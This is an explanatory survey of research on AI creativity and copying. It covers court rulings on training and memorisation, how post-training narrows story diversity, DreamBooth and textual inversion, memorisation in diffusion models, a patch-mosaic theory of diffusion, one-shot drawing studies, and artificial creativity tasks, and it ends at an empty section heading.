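The first American appeals court to consider whether AI training can be fair use ruled against the developer. In September 2026, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that ROSS had unfairly used Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law, to train a competing legal search engine. The decision settles little about generated prose, because ROSS's system only returned passages from existing judicial opinions. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed the case was not about generative AI.

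Music publishers want a California court to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's outputs. Anthropic replies that the training was fair use and that users cause any lyric outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). At a hearing in October 2026, the judge suggested that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. If the court adopts that view, recombining protected material could be lawful in some cases where reproducing it word for word would not be. At a later hearing, the same judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained of not getting clear answers about the kinds of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

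European courts have looked more closely at whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of its training pictures. In July 2026 the Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno in a case about six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) explains that the court held memorisation in the model to be itself a form of reproduction, and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work with some loss of detail. Because copyright applies country by country, a company that trained its model in the United States could face claims wherever it offers the model if the weights contain copies.

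American courts have not yet decided this point. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that under current law courts will most likely take a functional approach, treating a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They find this approach unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley formerly represented defendants in several AI cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.) By that standard, the Llama base model would probably contain copies of some of the test books. GPT-4o is a harder case because it produced *Coraline* only after fine-tuning, and a court would have to decide whether extraction that requires fine-tuning still counts as straightforward.

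## Stories before and after post-training

Post-training made Llama 3.1 far less likely to reproduce the novels it had memorised. It also changes the stories a model makes up. It probably gave GPT-4o its chatbot manner, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare GPT-4o with its base model. The OLMo models allow a better test because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, releases a version from each stage of training.

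### One model at four stages

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested an OLMo base model with 32 billion weights, and the same model after each of three stages of post-training. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The third was reinforcement fine-tuning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

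Each version wrote five continuations of human stories from each of four points, between 40 and 90 per cent of the way through. Most of the stories (3,023) came from the *New Yorker*, with another 230 from writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. The original endings served as the human standard.

To measure theme, a program turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the distance from each sentence to the next. The unevenness of a story is the standard deviation of these distances divided by their average. It is zero if all the distances are equal, and higher if the story dwells on one subject and then changes abruptly. For emotion, a classifier gave each sentence a label such as anger, curiosity or neutral. For style, another program represented how each sentence was written rather than what it was about, and the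 researchers calculated how much the continuations differed from one another. The table gives the results for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Measure | Human | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 26% | 14% | 13% |
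| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| Variation in style across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Variation in style among five continuations of one opening (base = 1) | – | 1 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The final model's unevenness of theme was 22 per cent below the human level. On average, its stories moved slightly further from sentence to sentence than the human endings did, but in more regular steps. Conflict and surprise fell well below human levels, while sadness and affection stayed fairly close to them. The classifier was right about only 66 per cent of test sentences. Its errors affected human and model text alike, so they probably make the differences look smaller than they are.

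The base model is a poor baseline. Its *New Yorker* continuations averaged about 41 words per sentence, against 16 in the originals, so some probably degenerated into run-on text. The sampling temperature of 1.2, which favours improbable words more than usual, may have contributed. The base model also received only the story, while the other versions were told to continue it. When Li and colleagues gave the base model a similar instruction, its variation in style on the *New Yorker* stories fell from 3.02 to 0.70 times the human level in that comparison, while its unevenness of theme hardly changed. Much of the stylistic variation that seems to be lost in supervised fine-tuning may therefore reflect the difference in prompts.

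The comparison between supervised fine-tuning and DPO doesn't have these problems, because both versions of the model received the same instruction and wrote continuations of similar length. Variation among the five continuations of the same opening fell by more than half after DPO. This is also the study's fairest measure of diversity, since it doesn't compare one model with hundreds of human authors.

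Three other model families changed in the same direction on theme and emotion, but less consistently on style. With Llama 3.1 8B, variation in style rose for the workshop and StoryStar stories. The final OLMo model wrote in much the same style whichever collection it was continuing, and that style was closer to the amateur stories than to those from the *New Yorker*.

Li and colleagues argue that post-training doesn't work like a good editor toning down an overwrought draft, because *New Yorker* stories are professionally edited and the final model's stories are further from them in style than the base model's are. But no readers took part in the study, so it can't show that anyone would find the flatter stories worse.

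### The diversity of many stories and the originality of one

A model could have originality without diversity if it answered every request with the same entirely new story. It could also recite a different published story each time, which would give it diversity but no originality. Post-training could therefore reduce either originality or diversity without affecting the other.

The evidence is fairly consistent that post-training makes models' stories less diverse. For *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) requested 16 stories per prompt from OLMo models with 7 billion weights. They calculated an effective number of different stories, which is 1 if all 16 have the same meaning and 16 if they have nothing in common. This number fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 after post-training. The wording became more varied, so the models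 were telling similar stories in different words. A judge model still rated the post-trained models' stories above the base model's in over 97 per cent of comparisons. Post-training therefore helps someone who wants one good story, but may be worse for someone who wants twenty to choose from.

Other large studies test finished models, so they can't separate post-training from earlier causes. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) found that 20 leading models gave less varied answers than human writers, and that larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the stronger claim that different models converge on the same few ideas. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. The paper reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

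Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. They found a river in 80.5 per cent of the answers, along with many rarer images, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They also criticised the original paper's similarity threshold, because 20 to 32 per cent of answer pairs with different ideas exceeded it. Pairs in the original data still exceeded it two to three times as often. Neither team collected human answers, so it is unclear how many people would also have written about a river.

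The results on originality conflict. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text could be assembled from phrases on the web. A program searches 900 million web documents for the text's word sequences. For a given minimum length *L*, it calculates the share of the text's words that are not in any matching sequence of at least *L* words. For example, if the only match in a ten-word sentence is its first six words, the share is 0.4 when *L* is 5 or 6, and 1 when *L* is 7. The index adds up the shares for a range of lengths, so long matches lower it most.

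Professional writers and historical figures scored 66.2 per cent higher on average than the models, which are now several generations old. Training on human preferences lowered the models' scores by 30.1 per cent on average, but by only 8.9 per cent when close paraphrases also counted as matches. This suggests that the training changed the models' phrasing more than their content. By contrast, Padmakumar and colleagues found that poetry was more original after post-training. A loss of diversity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that each story contains more borrowed text.

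### Why preference training narrows the output

The usual explanation begins with the people who rate answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that raters tend to prefer answers that are more probable under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. This may be because familiar text is easier to read and approve. A reward model trained on these ratings will then give typical answers extra reward.

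Training turns the bonus into probability. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and with this penalty the ideal result of training is

P_new(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here *r* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and β is the strength of the penalty. DPO aims at the same result without a separate reward model. Suppose all the answers are equally good and the reward contains only a typicality bonus, α·log P_old(y | x). The formula then becomes

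P_new(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x)^(1 + α/β)

and raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes the common answers more common. Say a model writes three kinds of story with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If α is three times β, the power is 4 and the new probabilities are about 87, 11 and 2 per cent. The chance that two requests return the same kind of story doubles, from 38 to 76 per cent, although no story has become any better.

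The reward can narrow the output even without biased raters. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to maximising the average reward. If one story scores 0.81 and another 0.80, a model gets the highest average reward by always writing the first. The penalty for drifting counteracts this pressure but doesn't remove it.

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) found traces of preference training in the stories models write. They collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 11 words, including the names Elias and Elara and words for lighthouses and clockmakers, appeared in 88.3 per cent of them. These words are uncommon in published fiction and pretraining data, but they occur in preference data that all four models' developers probably used. Lighthouse stories are rare even among the stories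 in post-training data, so a small dataset seems to have had a very large effect.

Human raters can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT judged some of the preference pairs for the smaller OLMo models. A model judge may favor typical writing, whether it learned to do so from people or in some other way.

### Attempts at repair

If the reward causes the narrowing, a different reward should reduce it. For *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) first trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 18 million tokens of creative writing, then restored the ability to follow instructions by adding back part of the weight change from ordinary post-training. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote a group of stories for each prompt, and a judge model labelled their genre, style, tone and names. A story received a higher reward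 if the group was spread evenly over the genres, styles and tones, and if its names didn't appear in the other stories. A name such as Elias added nothing to the reward if it appeared in every story in the group. Only stories above a minimum quality received this reward, because otherwise the model could have earned it by writing varied nonsense.

Diversity scores rose by more than 9 per cent on average compared with other methods, while quality held steady. The gain is modest compared with the loss of more than half that Karouzos and colleagues measured, although the two studies use different scales. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also reports better quality and diversity than standard reinforcement fine-tuning, with models of 8 and 70 billion weights.

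Preference training can also reward unusual answers. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that favours rare but good answers, and another, Creative Preference Optimization, that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to mark parts of its text and write them more like a base model. Annotators rated the results more creative than those of ordinary post-trained models in 70.3 per cent of cases.

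Users can try an easier remedy called verbalized sampling, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). They ask for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then draw one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested models on simple questions with many valid answers and counted how many of those answers appeared among the first 100 responses. GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent when told to list everything and 87.2 per cent when it also had to give probabilities. A Llama model with 8 billion weights covered 92.4 and 93.8 per cent, respectively.

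Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased the diversity of metaphors, but longer stories seem harder to vary. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) describes a test that gave each model all its earlier stories before it wrote the next. The models repeated themselves less, but overall diversity hardly improved.

In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tried to train creativity indirectly, through the word game Codenames. A player gives a one-word clue that should lead teammates to several target words and away from the others. For example, "platform" could link "chair", "altar" and "stage". They trained three Qwen3 models on a simplified version of the game, with rewards for correct guesses.

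The largest model, with 8 billion weights, improved on 20 of 23 creativity measures, but mostly by very little. Its score on a test of longer stories rose from 48.2 to 48.8 out of 100. When the researchers asked it 100 times for ten unrelated words, the share of different words among the 1,000 answers rose from 25.9 to 28.3 per cent. This share fell in the two smaller models, from 15.8 to 10.6 per cent in one and from 20.1 to 10.1 per cent in the other. The fall is unsurprising, because the training rewarded successful clues and guesses, not variety. The study did not compare this training with reinforcement fine-tuning on another task, so the small gains may have nothing to do with word association.

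### Fine-tuning and its goal

Fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model's output less varied. After supervised fine-tuning, a model that predicted perfectly would be as varied as the source of its training data. Skobelev and colleagues tested this on opinion surveys and programming problems. They divided the typical similarity between two of a model's answers by the same figure for people. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as diverse as people's, and a higher ratio means they are less diverse.

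On the surveys, three of the four models started with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and all four came close to 1 after enough fine-tuning. On the programming problems, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides. Too little data could leave a model either too uniform or too varied. Stories are much longer and more open-ended than survey answers, so a model might need far more data to match the variety of human fiction.

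The OLMo results suggest that the training data also affects diversity. Karouzos and colleagues compared models that went through the same kinds of training on different material. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of two teacher models removed 62 per cent of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks. Further supervised fine-tuning on material from more sources reduced the loss to 38 per cent. DPO then removed another 23 points from this more varied model, but only 4 points from the two-teacher model, which had less diversity left. Reinforcement fine-tuning applied directly to the base model preserved nearly all the diversity of its stories. It didn't make the stories better, though, probably because none of the rewards were for creative writing. They won only about half of their comparisons with the base model's stories.

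Fine-tuning a model to give varied answers on one task can still damage its output on others. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a small, post-trained Llama model to match the spread of 100 people's answers to questions from the game show *Family Feud*. Jo then asked the model for a short story and a joke 100 times each and read the results. About a third of the stories broke off early, and more of them than before were about a girl in a village. The jokes became more varied but consistently stopped before the punchline. The model had probably learned to stop early because the training answers were only a few words long. Jo saw no change in the model's free-form answers after instead training it on single-letter answers to opinion questions.

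Fine-tuning itself caused the broken stories, because training on short answers changed weights that the model also uses for fiction. The steady narrowing in ordinary post-training comes mainly from the training goal, either because the model learns to imitate a few sources or because the reward is higher for one typical kind of answer. For fiction, this conclusion is still partly inferred from other tasks. A direct test would fine-tune one base model on stories by many human authors and a copy on the same number of stories by a single chatbot, then compare how varied their stories are.

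## Images made from a handful of examples

The models that imitated novelists were trained on whole books, but an image generator can learn what a particular dog looks like from three to five photographs and then make pictures of the dog in places it has never been. With so few examples, anyone can compare them with a new picture and see what came from them. The contribution of pretraining is harder to trace, but some of the experiments isolate it fairly well.

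### Diffusion, DreamBooth and textual inversion

Most of these generators are diffusion models. During training, a program mixes a picture *x* with random noise ε,

z = αx + σε

and the network estimates *x* from the noisy version *z*, the noise level and a numerical encoding of the caption. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the real picture. Training covers every level of noise, from a slight grain to a picture that has disappeared completely. To make a new picture, a program starts with pure noise and uses the network's estimates to remove a little of it at a time, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. Different starting noise leads to a different picture.

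A pretrained model can draw many kinds of dog, but no prompt reliably produces a particular dog. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) tried a long description of a yellow alarm clock, including the number three on its face, but the model still produced other clocks. Their method, now several generations old, fine-tunes the model so that a new name refers to the user's subject.

The user labels every photograph "a [V] dog", where [V] is a name that Ruiz and colleagues make from one to three rare tokens in the model's vocabulary. An ordinary word such as "special" makes a poor name, because training would first have to detach it from its usual meaning. A random string such as "xxy5syt00" is little better, since the tokenizer may split it into single letters that already have strong associations.

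All layers of the network then train on the labelled photographs. By itself this causes two problems. The model begins to draw the user's dog when the prompt asks for any dog, a kind of forgetting known as language drift, and it tends to repeat the poses in the photographs. To prevent this, the original model first makes about 1,000 pictures of "a dog", and the loss gets a second term:

loss = error on the user's photographs ("a [V] dog") + λ · error on the model's own pictures ("a dog")

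With λ set to 1, about 1,000 training steps are enough, which took five minutes on a single processor.

Ruiz and colleagues trained models of 15 subjects with and without the loss term for the model's own pictures. The term mostly protected the meaning of class words such as "dog". Without it, other members of the class came to look much more like the subject (a similarity of 0.664, against 0.493 with it). Adding the term had little effect on variety, raising diversity among pictures made from the same prompt from 0.371 to 0.391, and slightly reduced likeness to the subject.

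*An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) introduced textual inversion at about the same time. This method leaves the network unchanged. A text encoder represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding. Textual inversion uses the same denoising loss on three to five pictures, but adjusts only the embedding of one invented word, until the prompt "a photo of" followed by that word leads the model to reconstruct the pictures. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (2023) gives the size of an embedding as about 30 kilobytes and that of a DreamBooth model as more than 5 gigabytes.

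The method falls between fine-tuning and prompting because it trains part of the prompt, the embedding of a new word. Given the right input, the pretrained model could already produce anything the new word can make it produce. The more exactly the embedding reproduces the subject, the harder it tends to be to place that subject in new scenes.

Ruiz and colleagues compared DreamBooth with textual inversion, running both on Stable Diffusion. They showed 72 people photographs of a subject and one generated picture from each method, and collected 1,800 answers. Participants judged DreamBooth's picture closer to the subject in 68 per cent of comparisons and textual inversion's in 22 per cent, and were undecided about the rest. They judged DreamBooth's picture a better match for the prompt in 81 per cent of comparisons and textual inversion's in 12 per cent. Changing the network's weights, as DreamBooth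 does, evidently captured details that textual inversion's single new word could not. The participants didn't judge whether the pictures were original, and a near copy of a photograph would have done well on likeness.

### What the photographs supply

The label "a [V] dog" includes the word "dog" so that the model can use what it learned about dogs in pretraining. Ruiz and colleagues tested how much this matters by training on five subjects with the right class word, a wrong one or none. An automatic score for likeness to the subject was 0.744 with the right word, 0.454 with a wrong word and 0.303 with no word, compared with an average of 0.774 for real photographs of the same subject. When they labelled a backpack as a can, some of the generated backpacks were cylindrical.

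The photographs supply the dog's markings, colours and face shape. Nearly everything else comes from pretraining, including how a dog's body bends, what the Acropolis looks like and how a shadow falls on stone. Given four frontal photographs of a cat, the model drew it from behind, above and below. No photograph showed the cat's back, so the fur pattern there is a guess based on other cats. The pattern is new in the sense that it matches nothing in the fine-tuning set, but it probably differs from the real cat's.

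An image of a dog at the Acropolis is combinational creativity, but the user supplies the combination in the prompt. The user also supplies the idea when asking for a cross between a particular Chow Chow and another species, but the model has more to work out, because neither the photographs nor the prompt specifies what the animal would look like. Ruiz and colleagues show several such crosses in which the dog's face is still recognisable on a different body.

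The reported failures fit this division of labour. The model sometimes failed to draw unusual settings, such as the International Space Station or the moon. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that it had learned too little about these places or that its training data rarely showed such a subject there. In other pictures the setting altered the subject, as when a backpack changed colour with its surroundings. When a prompt described a scene like the one in the example photographs, the model sometimes nearly reproduced them. It also produced fewer variations of rarer kinds of subject than of dogs and cats. Recombination seems to work best where pretraining has covered similar combinations.

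Personalisation has since moved from training a new model for each subject to feeding features of the reference pictures directly into the diffusion process, as *UniVerse* (2026) describes. This is the closest equivalent in images to few-shot prompting. *CRAFT* (2026) combines this approach with fine-tuning. It uses rewards to fine-tune the attention layers of an existing model, FLUX.2-klein, which then works from reference pictures. On a current benchmark it averages 81.62 for prompts with one subject and 71.32 for prompts with several, so keeping subjects distinct is still difficult. The fine-tuning raised the overall score by 5.43 points, mainly through better likeness, so the existing model already had most of the ability.

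### When a fine-tuned image model copies

A model fine-tuned on a few photographs of a dog should learn the dog's face without memorising the photographs themselves. In *Revealing Subtle Phenotypes in Small Microscopy Datasets Using Latent Diffusion Models*, Bourou, Castaño Segade and colleagues (2025) tested how many images a model needs to get past copying, using microscope images of breast cancer cells. They fine-tuned two copies of Stable Diffusion 2 on separate sets of images of the same kind, then gave both copies the same starting noise. If the models have learned what such cells look like in general, they should produce nearly the same picture despite their different training images, whereas models that have memorised will each produce something close to one of their own training images.

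With 10 training images, all four fine-tuning methods in the study memorised the images. With 50, the two methods that train few parameters began to generalise. These were LoRA and SVDiff, which adjusts only the strengths of patterns already present in each weight matrix. Full fine-tuning, and fine-tuning of all the attention layers, struggled to generalise even with more images. The result suggests that training few parameters can protect against copying, but it comes from a single set of cell images, and the improvement at 50 images was only partial.

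DreamBooth trains every layer on at most half as many pictures and still puts dogs in new places, but its task is different. The microscopy models had to produce more images of the same kind as the training set, and DreamBooth also tends to copy in that situation. DreamBooth prompts describe something different from the training pictures, and the model can draw on its extensive knowledge of dogs and beaches. Stable Diffusion's pretraining on pictures from the web probably taught it much less about stained cells.

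The number of copies of each picture also matters. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, cite earlier work that found that dataset size, duplication and model capacity affect memorisation, and that LoRA memorises more at higher ranks. To produce strong memorisation in their own experiments, they added 50 pictures to the training set and repeated each one 50 times. They then asked where in the LoRA update the copied pictures were.

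Like any matrix, the update can be written as a sum of simple pieces:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece of the update responds to one pattern in its input, *v*, and adds one pattern to its output, *u*, with strength σ. Yu and colleagues also broke the pretrained weight matrix into pieces like these and kept its strongest patterns. They scored each piece of the update by how much of *u* and *v* lies within those patterns, from 0 for none to 1 for all, then divided the pieces into two groups, using the average score for random patterns as the cutoff.

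The model copied the repeated pictures no more than the original model did when it had only the high-scoring pieces, and its pictures looked just as good. With only the low-scoring pieces, it kept copying and its pictures got worse. A filter based on this result reduced similarity to the repeated pictures from 0.93 to 0.52 for a set of celebrity faces and from 0.76 to 0.57 for a set of Pokémon. Values around 0.5 usually mean that copying is unlikely. Removing the duplicates before training worked about as well for the faces (0.53) but less well for the Pokémon (0.65).

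This suggests that copying depends on changes that pretraining left little foundation for, while useful adaptation mostly adjusts patterns the model already had. But Yu and colleagues created the memorisation deliberately, and they note that it is fairly weak in ordinary LoRA training. They also applied the filter to 20 LoRAs that users had shared online, including ones for anime characters such as Goku, and ten raters found it the best of five methods at suppressing the character in every case. People download a Goku LoRA to make pictures of Goku, so the low-scoring pieces may hold whatever is specific to the training pictures, including a subject the user wanted the model to learn.

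### The patch-mosaic theory

None of this explains why a diffusion model produces anything new. According to *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025), a model that did its training task perfectly would return only training pictures.

The best possible estimate of the picture behind the noise is an average of all the training pictures, each weighted by the probability that the noisy picture came from it. Leaving aside the fading factor α, the weight of training picture *xᵢ* is proportional to

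exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖z − xᵢ‖² is the squared distance between the two pictures, added up over all pixels. Suppose there are two training pictures, at squared distances of 10 and 12. When σ² is 1, the nearer one has 2.7 times the weight of the other. When σ² has fallen to 0.1, the same distances give it about 22,000 times the weight. Each step also moves the noisy picture towards the one with more weight, which increases that weight further. By the end, the process has arrived at a single training picture.

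Real models produce new pictures, so something must keep them from reaching this perfect solution. Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image, and identified two properties that prevent them from reaching it. Locality means that the estimate for a pixel depends only on a neighbourhood around it. Equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network treats a patch the same way wherever it lies. They derived the best estimate a network can make under either or both constraints, and the pictures that would result.

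| Constraint | Possible pictures |
|---|---|
| None | The training pictures |
| Equivariance | The training pictures, shifted to any position |
| Locality | Mosaics of training patches, each in its original position |
| Both | Mosaics of training patches from any position |

Most of the novelty comes from locality. Each neighbourhood converges to a training patch independently, so distant neighbourhoods can converge to patches from different pictures. With five training pictures and four regions that don't affect one another, each region can match any of the five pictures, which gives at most 5⁴ = 625 combinations, only 5 of which are the originals. If patches can also move between regions, each region can match any of 20 patches, and the limit rises to 20⁴ = 160,000.

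In a real picture, neighbourhoods overlap, which rules out many combinations. Every pixel has to match the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example uses one black and one white training picture and neighbourhoods of three by three pixels. In the resulting pictures, each pixel has the majority colour of its neighbourhood. Even under this rule, the two blank pictures can produce a huge number of different blotchy ones.

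To test the theory, they gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the two pictures. The formula requires no training. Its only setting is a neighbourhood size, which shrinks as the noise disappears and which they calibrated to the trained networks. They report a median r² (1 is a perfect match) of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best network on each of four collections: handwritten digits, clothing, small colour photographs and faces. Their more detailed results give 0.90 for the colour photographs, which is still very close for a prediction of individual pictures.

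The formula also predicted the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the neighbourhoods are less than about five pixels wide, so the estimate in one part of the picture takes no account of how many legs are forming elsewhere. The training set contained no such trousers, so any matching test would count them as original, even though they are useless.

The theory partly supports the sceptics, since these networks do stitch together pieces of their training images. But the final pieces are only a few pixels across, and the results can differ greatly from every training image.

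The theory covers small convolutional networks trained from scratch on simple collections. Current image generators also use attention, which connects distant parts of a picture and so breaks the theory's assumption of locality. For one small network with attention, the theory's predictions had a median r² of 0.77 on the colour photographs, compared with 0.48 for the formula that returns only training pictures. The network often seemed to turn the mosaic that the theory predicted into a coherent object. The theory also doesn't address fine-tuning, where a DreamBooth model draws on both a vast pretraining collection and a few photographs.

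Later work has extended the theory without removing these limits. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) applies similar reasoning to diffusion models that produce sequences of symbols, but leaves attention to future work. In *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory* (2026), Neogi and Iqbal use methods from physics to predict how distant pixels become related as the noise disappears. They test their predictions on an artificial example and on handwritten digits.

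### Drawing from a single example

People can't produce photographs by hand, so comparisons with human ability mostly use simple drawings. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) collected 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. They gave people and a computer model one example of an unfamiliar character and had each produce new versions of it.

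Their model, which was not a neural network, represented a character as a small program for moving a pen, with strokes, parts of strokes and rules for how the strokes join. From the example, it worked out which programs could plausibly have drawn the character, then ran one again with slight variations. It had already learned from 30 other alphabets, including recordings of the pen movements, which strokes and joins are common. So, like a pretrained model, it had learned a good deal before it saw the single example.

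Judges saw nine human drawings beside nine by the model and tried to pick out the model's. They were right 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, and only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. Building characters out of reusable parts was important to the model's success, since judges identified its drawings 65 per cent of the time when the researchers restricted it to characters made of a single stroke.

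A harder task was to invent a character that would fit into an unfamiliar alphabet, after seeing a few of its letters. Judges trying to tell the model's characters from human ones were right 49 per cent of the time on average, but 8 of the 35 did significantly better than chance and 10 did significantly worse. About half the judges could therefore apparently tell the two kinds apart, though most of those mistook the model's characters for the human ones. The model's characters passed as human work, which is some evidence of quality, but the judges didn't rate their originality.

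Neural networks were slow to catch up. Four years later, in the progress report *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) found that the networks' new versions of a character sometimes varied too much and sometimes too little. Inventing characters for an alphabet was still a wide open problem for the networks.

Diffusion models brought a large improvement. Boutin, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models as Artists*, trained them on quick sketches of 550 kinds of object and tested them on 115 others, with one example of each. They used one neural network to measure how far each sketch was from the example, which was their measure of originality, and another to test whether the sketch was recognisable, meaning that the network classified it correctly. A model could easily raise its originality alone by scribbling, or its recognisability alone by copying the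 example. At an originality of 0.75, human sketches were recognisable 96 per cent of the time, and sketches by two diffusion models about 92 and 87 per cent of the time.

A setting called guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the example on each denoising step, made the models' sketches easier to recognise but also closer to the example. No guidance setting matched the human sketches at high originality. Boutin and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of a sketch that identify it. For a cat's head, people marked the ears, whereas the model relied on the whole outline. The researchers speculate that people can vary a drawing more freely because fewer of its features have to stay the same.

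The comparison is uneven because the people and the models worked from different information. The human sketches came from an online game in which players saw the name of an object and had 20 seconds to draw it. They never saw the example that the models worked from. Knowing what the object was and having no example to copy could explain part of the human advantage in originality.

*Latent Representation Matters* (Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues, 2024) describes the gap as almost closed. Its models first compress each sketch into 128 numbers, and the best ones learned to place sketches of the same kind close together in this compressed form. These models came very close to people in average originality and recognisability. But the earlier study found the largest differences among the most original sketches, and averages can hide those differences. Both studies also used networks to score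 the sketches, and these scores may not match how people see them. For visual creativity more broadly, *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity* (Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues, 2025) still reports a difference between people and image generators.

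## Small tasks in which original outputs can be counted

Researchers can measure originality exactly in an artificial task, whereas neural-network scores and n-gram counts give only a rough idea of it. They can invent a set of facts or rules, fine-tune a model on examples, and have a program check every output against the whole fine-tuning set. Nagarajan and colleagues designed four such tasks in a study that won an outstanding paper award at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. The tasks use arbitrary numbers as symbols, so the facts can't have been in a model's pretraining data.

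### Siblings, triangles, circles and lines

Sibling discovery uses an invented family tree in which each of 5 parents has 500 children. A training example names two children and then the parent they share, as in "b, i, Y". The model never sees the tree, so it has to work out from the examples which child belongs to which parent, then produce sibling pairs it hasn't seen together. The everyday counterpart is the pun about spies and sneakers, in which "shoes" and "spies" are the children and "sneakers", the punchline planned in advance, is the parent.

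Triangle discovery uses a network of 999 points, each linked to only a few others. A third of the training examples are triangles, or three points all linked to one another, and the rest are single links. The model must find triangles it hasn't seen. Nagarajan and colleagues compare this to writing Benjamin Franklin's line "Your argument is sound, nothing but sound", because both senses of "sound" have to suit an argument and share a word. Finding a feedback loop in ecology or economics is a similar problem, because A must encourage B, B must encourage C, and C must encourage A.

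The other two tasks involve no stored facts. In circle construction, the model lists the links between nine points in a scrambled order, and the list is valid if it can be rearranged into a closed ring. With four points, "C–D, A–B, D–A, B–C" is valid because it can become A–B, B–C, C–D, D–A. In line construction, the links must form an open chain instead of a ring. A list that differs only in its labels counts as a repeat, so "R–S, P–Q, S–P, Q–R" would repeat the four-point example. Both tasks are analogous to designing a puzzle or a mystery plot, where the pieces must resolve according to rules. In Boden's terms, the discovery tasks are combinational and the construction tasks are exploratory.

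### The score

The score, which the researchers call algorithmic creativity, is

score = number of different outputs that are coherent and absent from the training set ÷ number of all outputs

Suppose a model produces 10 outputs for the sibling task. Three are copies of training examples, and two are incoherent because the children don't share the named parent. The other five are valid and unseen, but one repeats another, which leaves four different outputs and a score of 0.4. The order of the siblings makes no difference, so "b, i, Y" and "i, b, Y" are the same output.

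Even a perfect model, one that chose valid combinations completely at random, would score about 0.92 rather than 1. The five parents allow about 624,000 different combinations of two siblings and their parent, and the fine-tuning set for the largest model had 50,000 examples, so about 8 per cent of random choices would match a training example.

### Training on one token and on many

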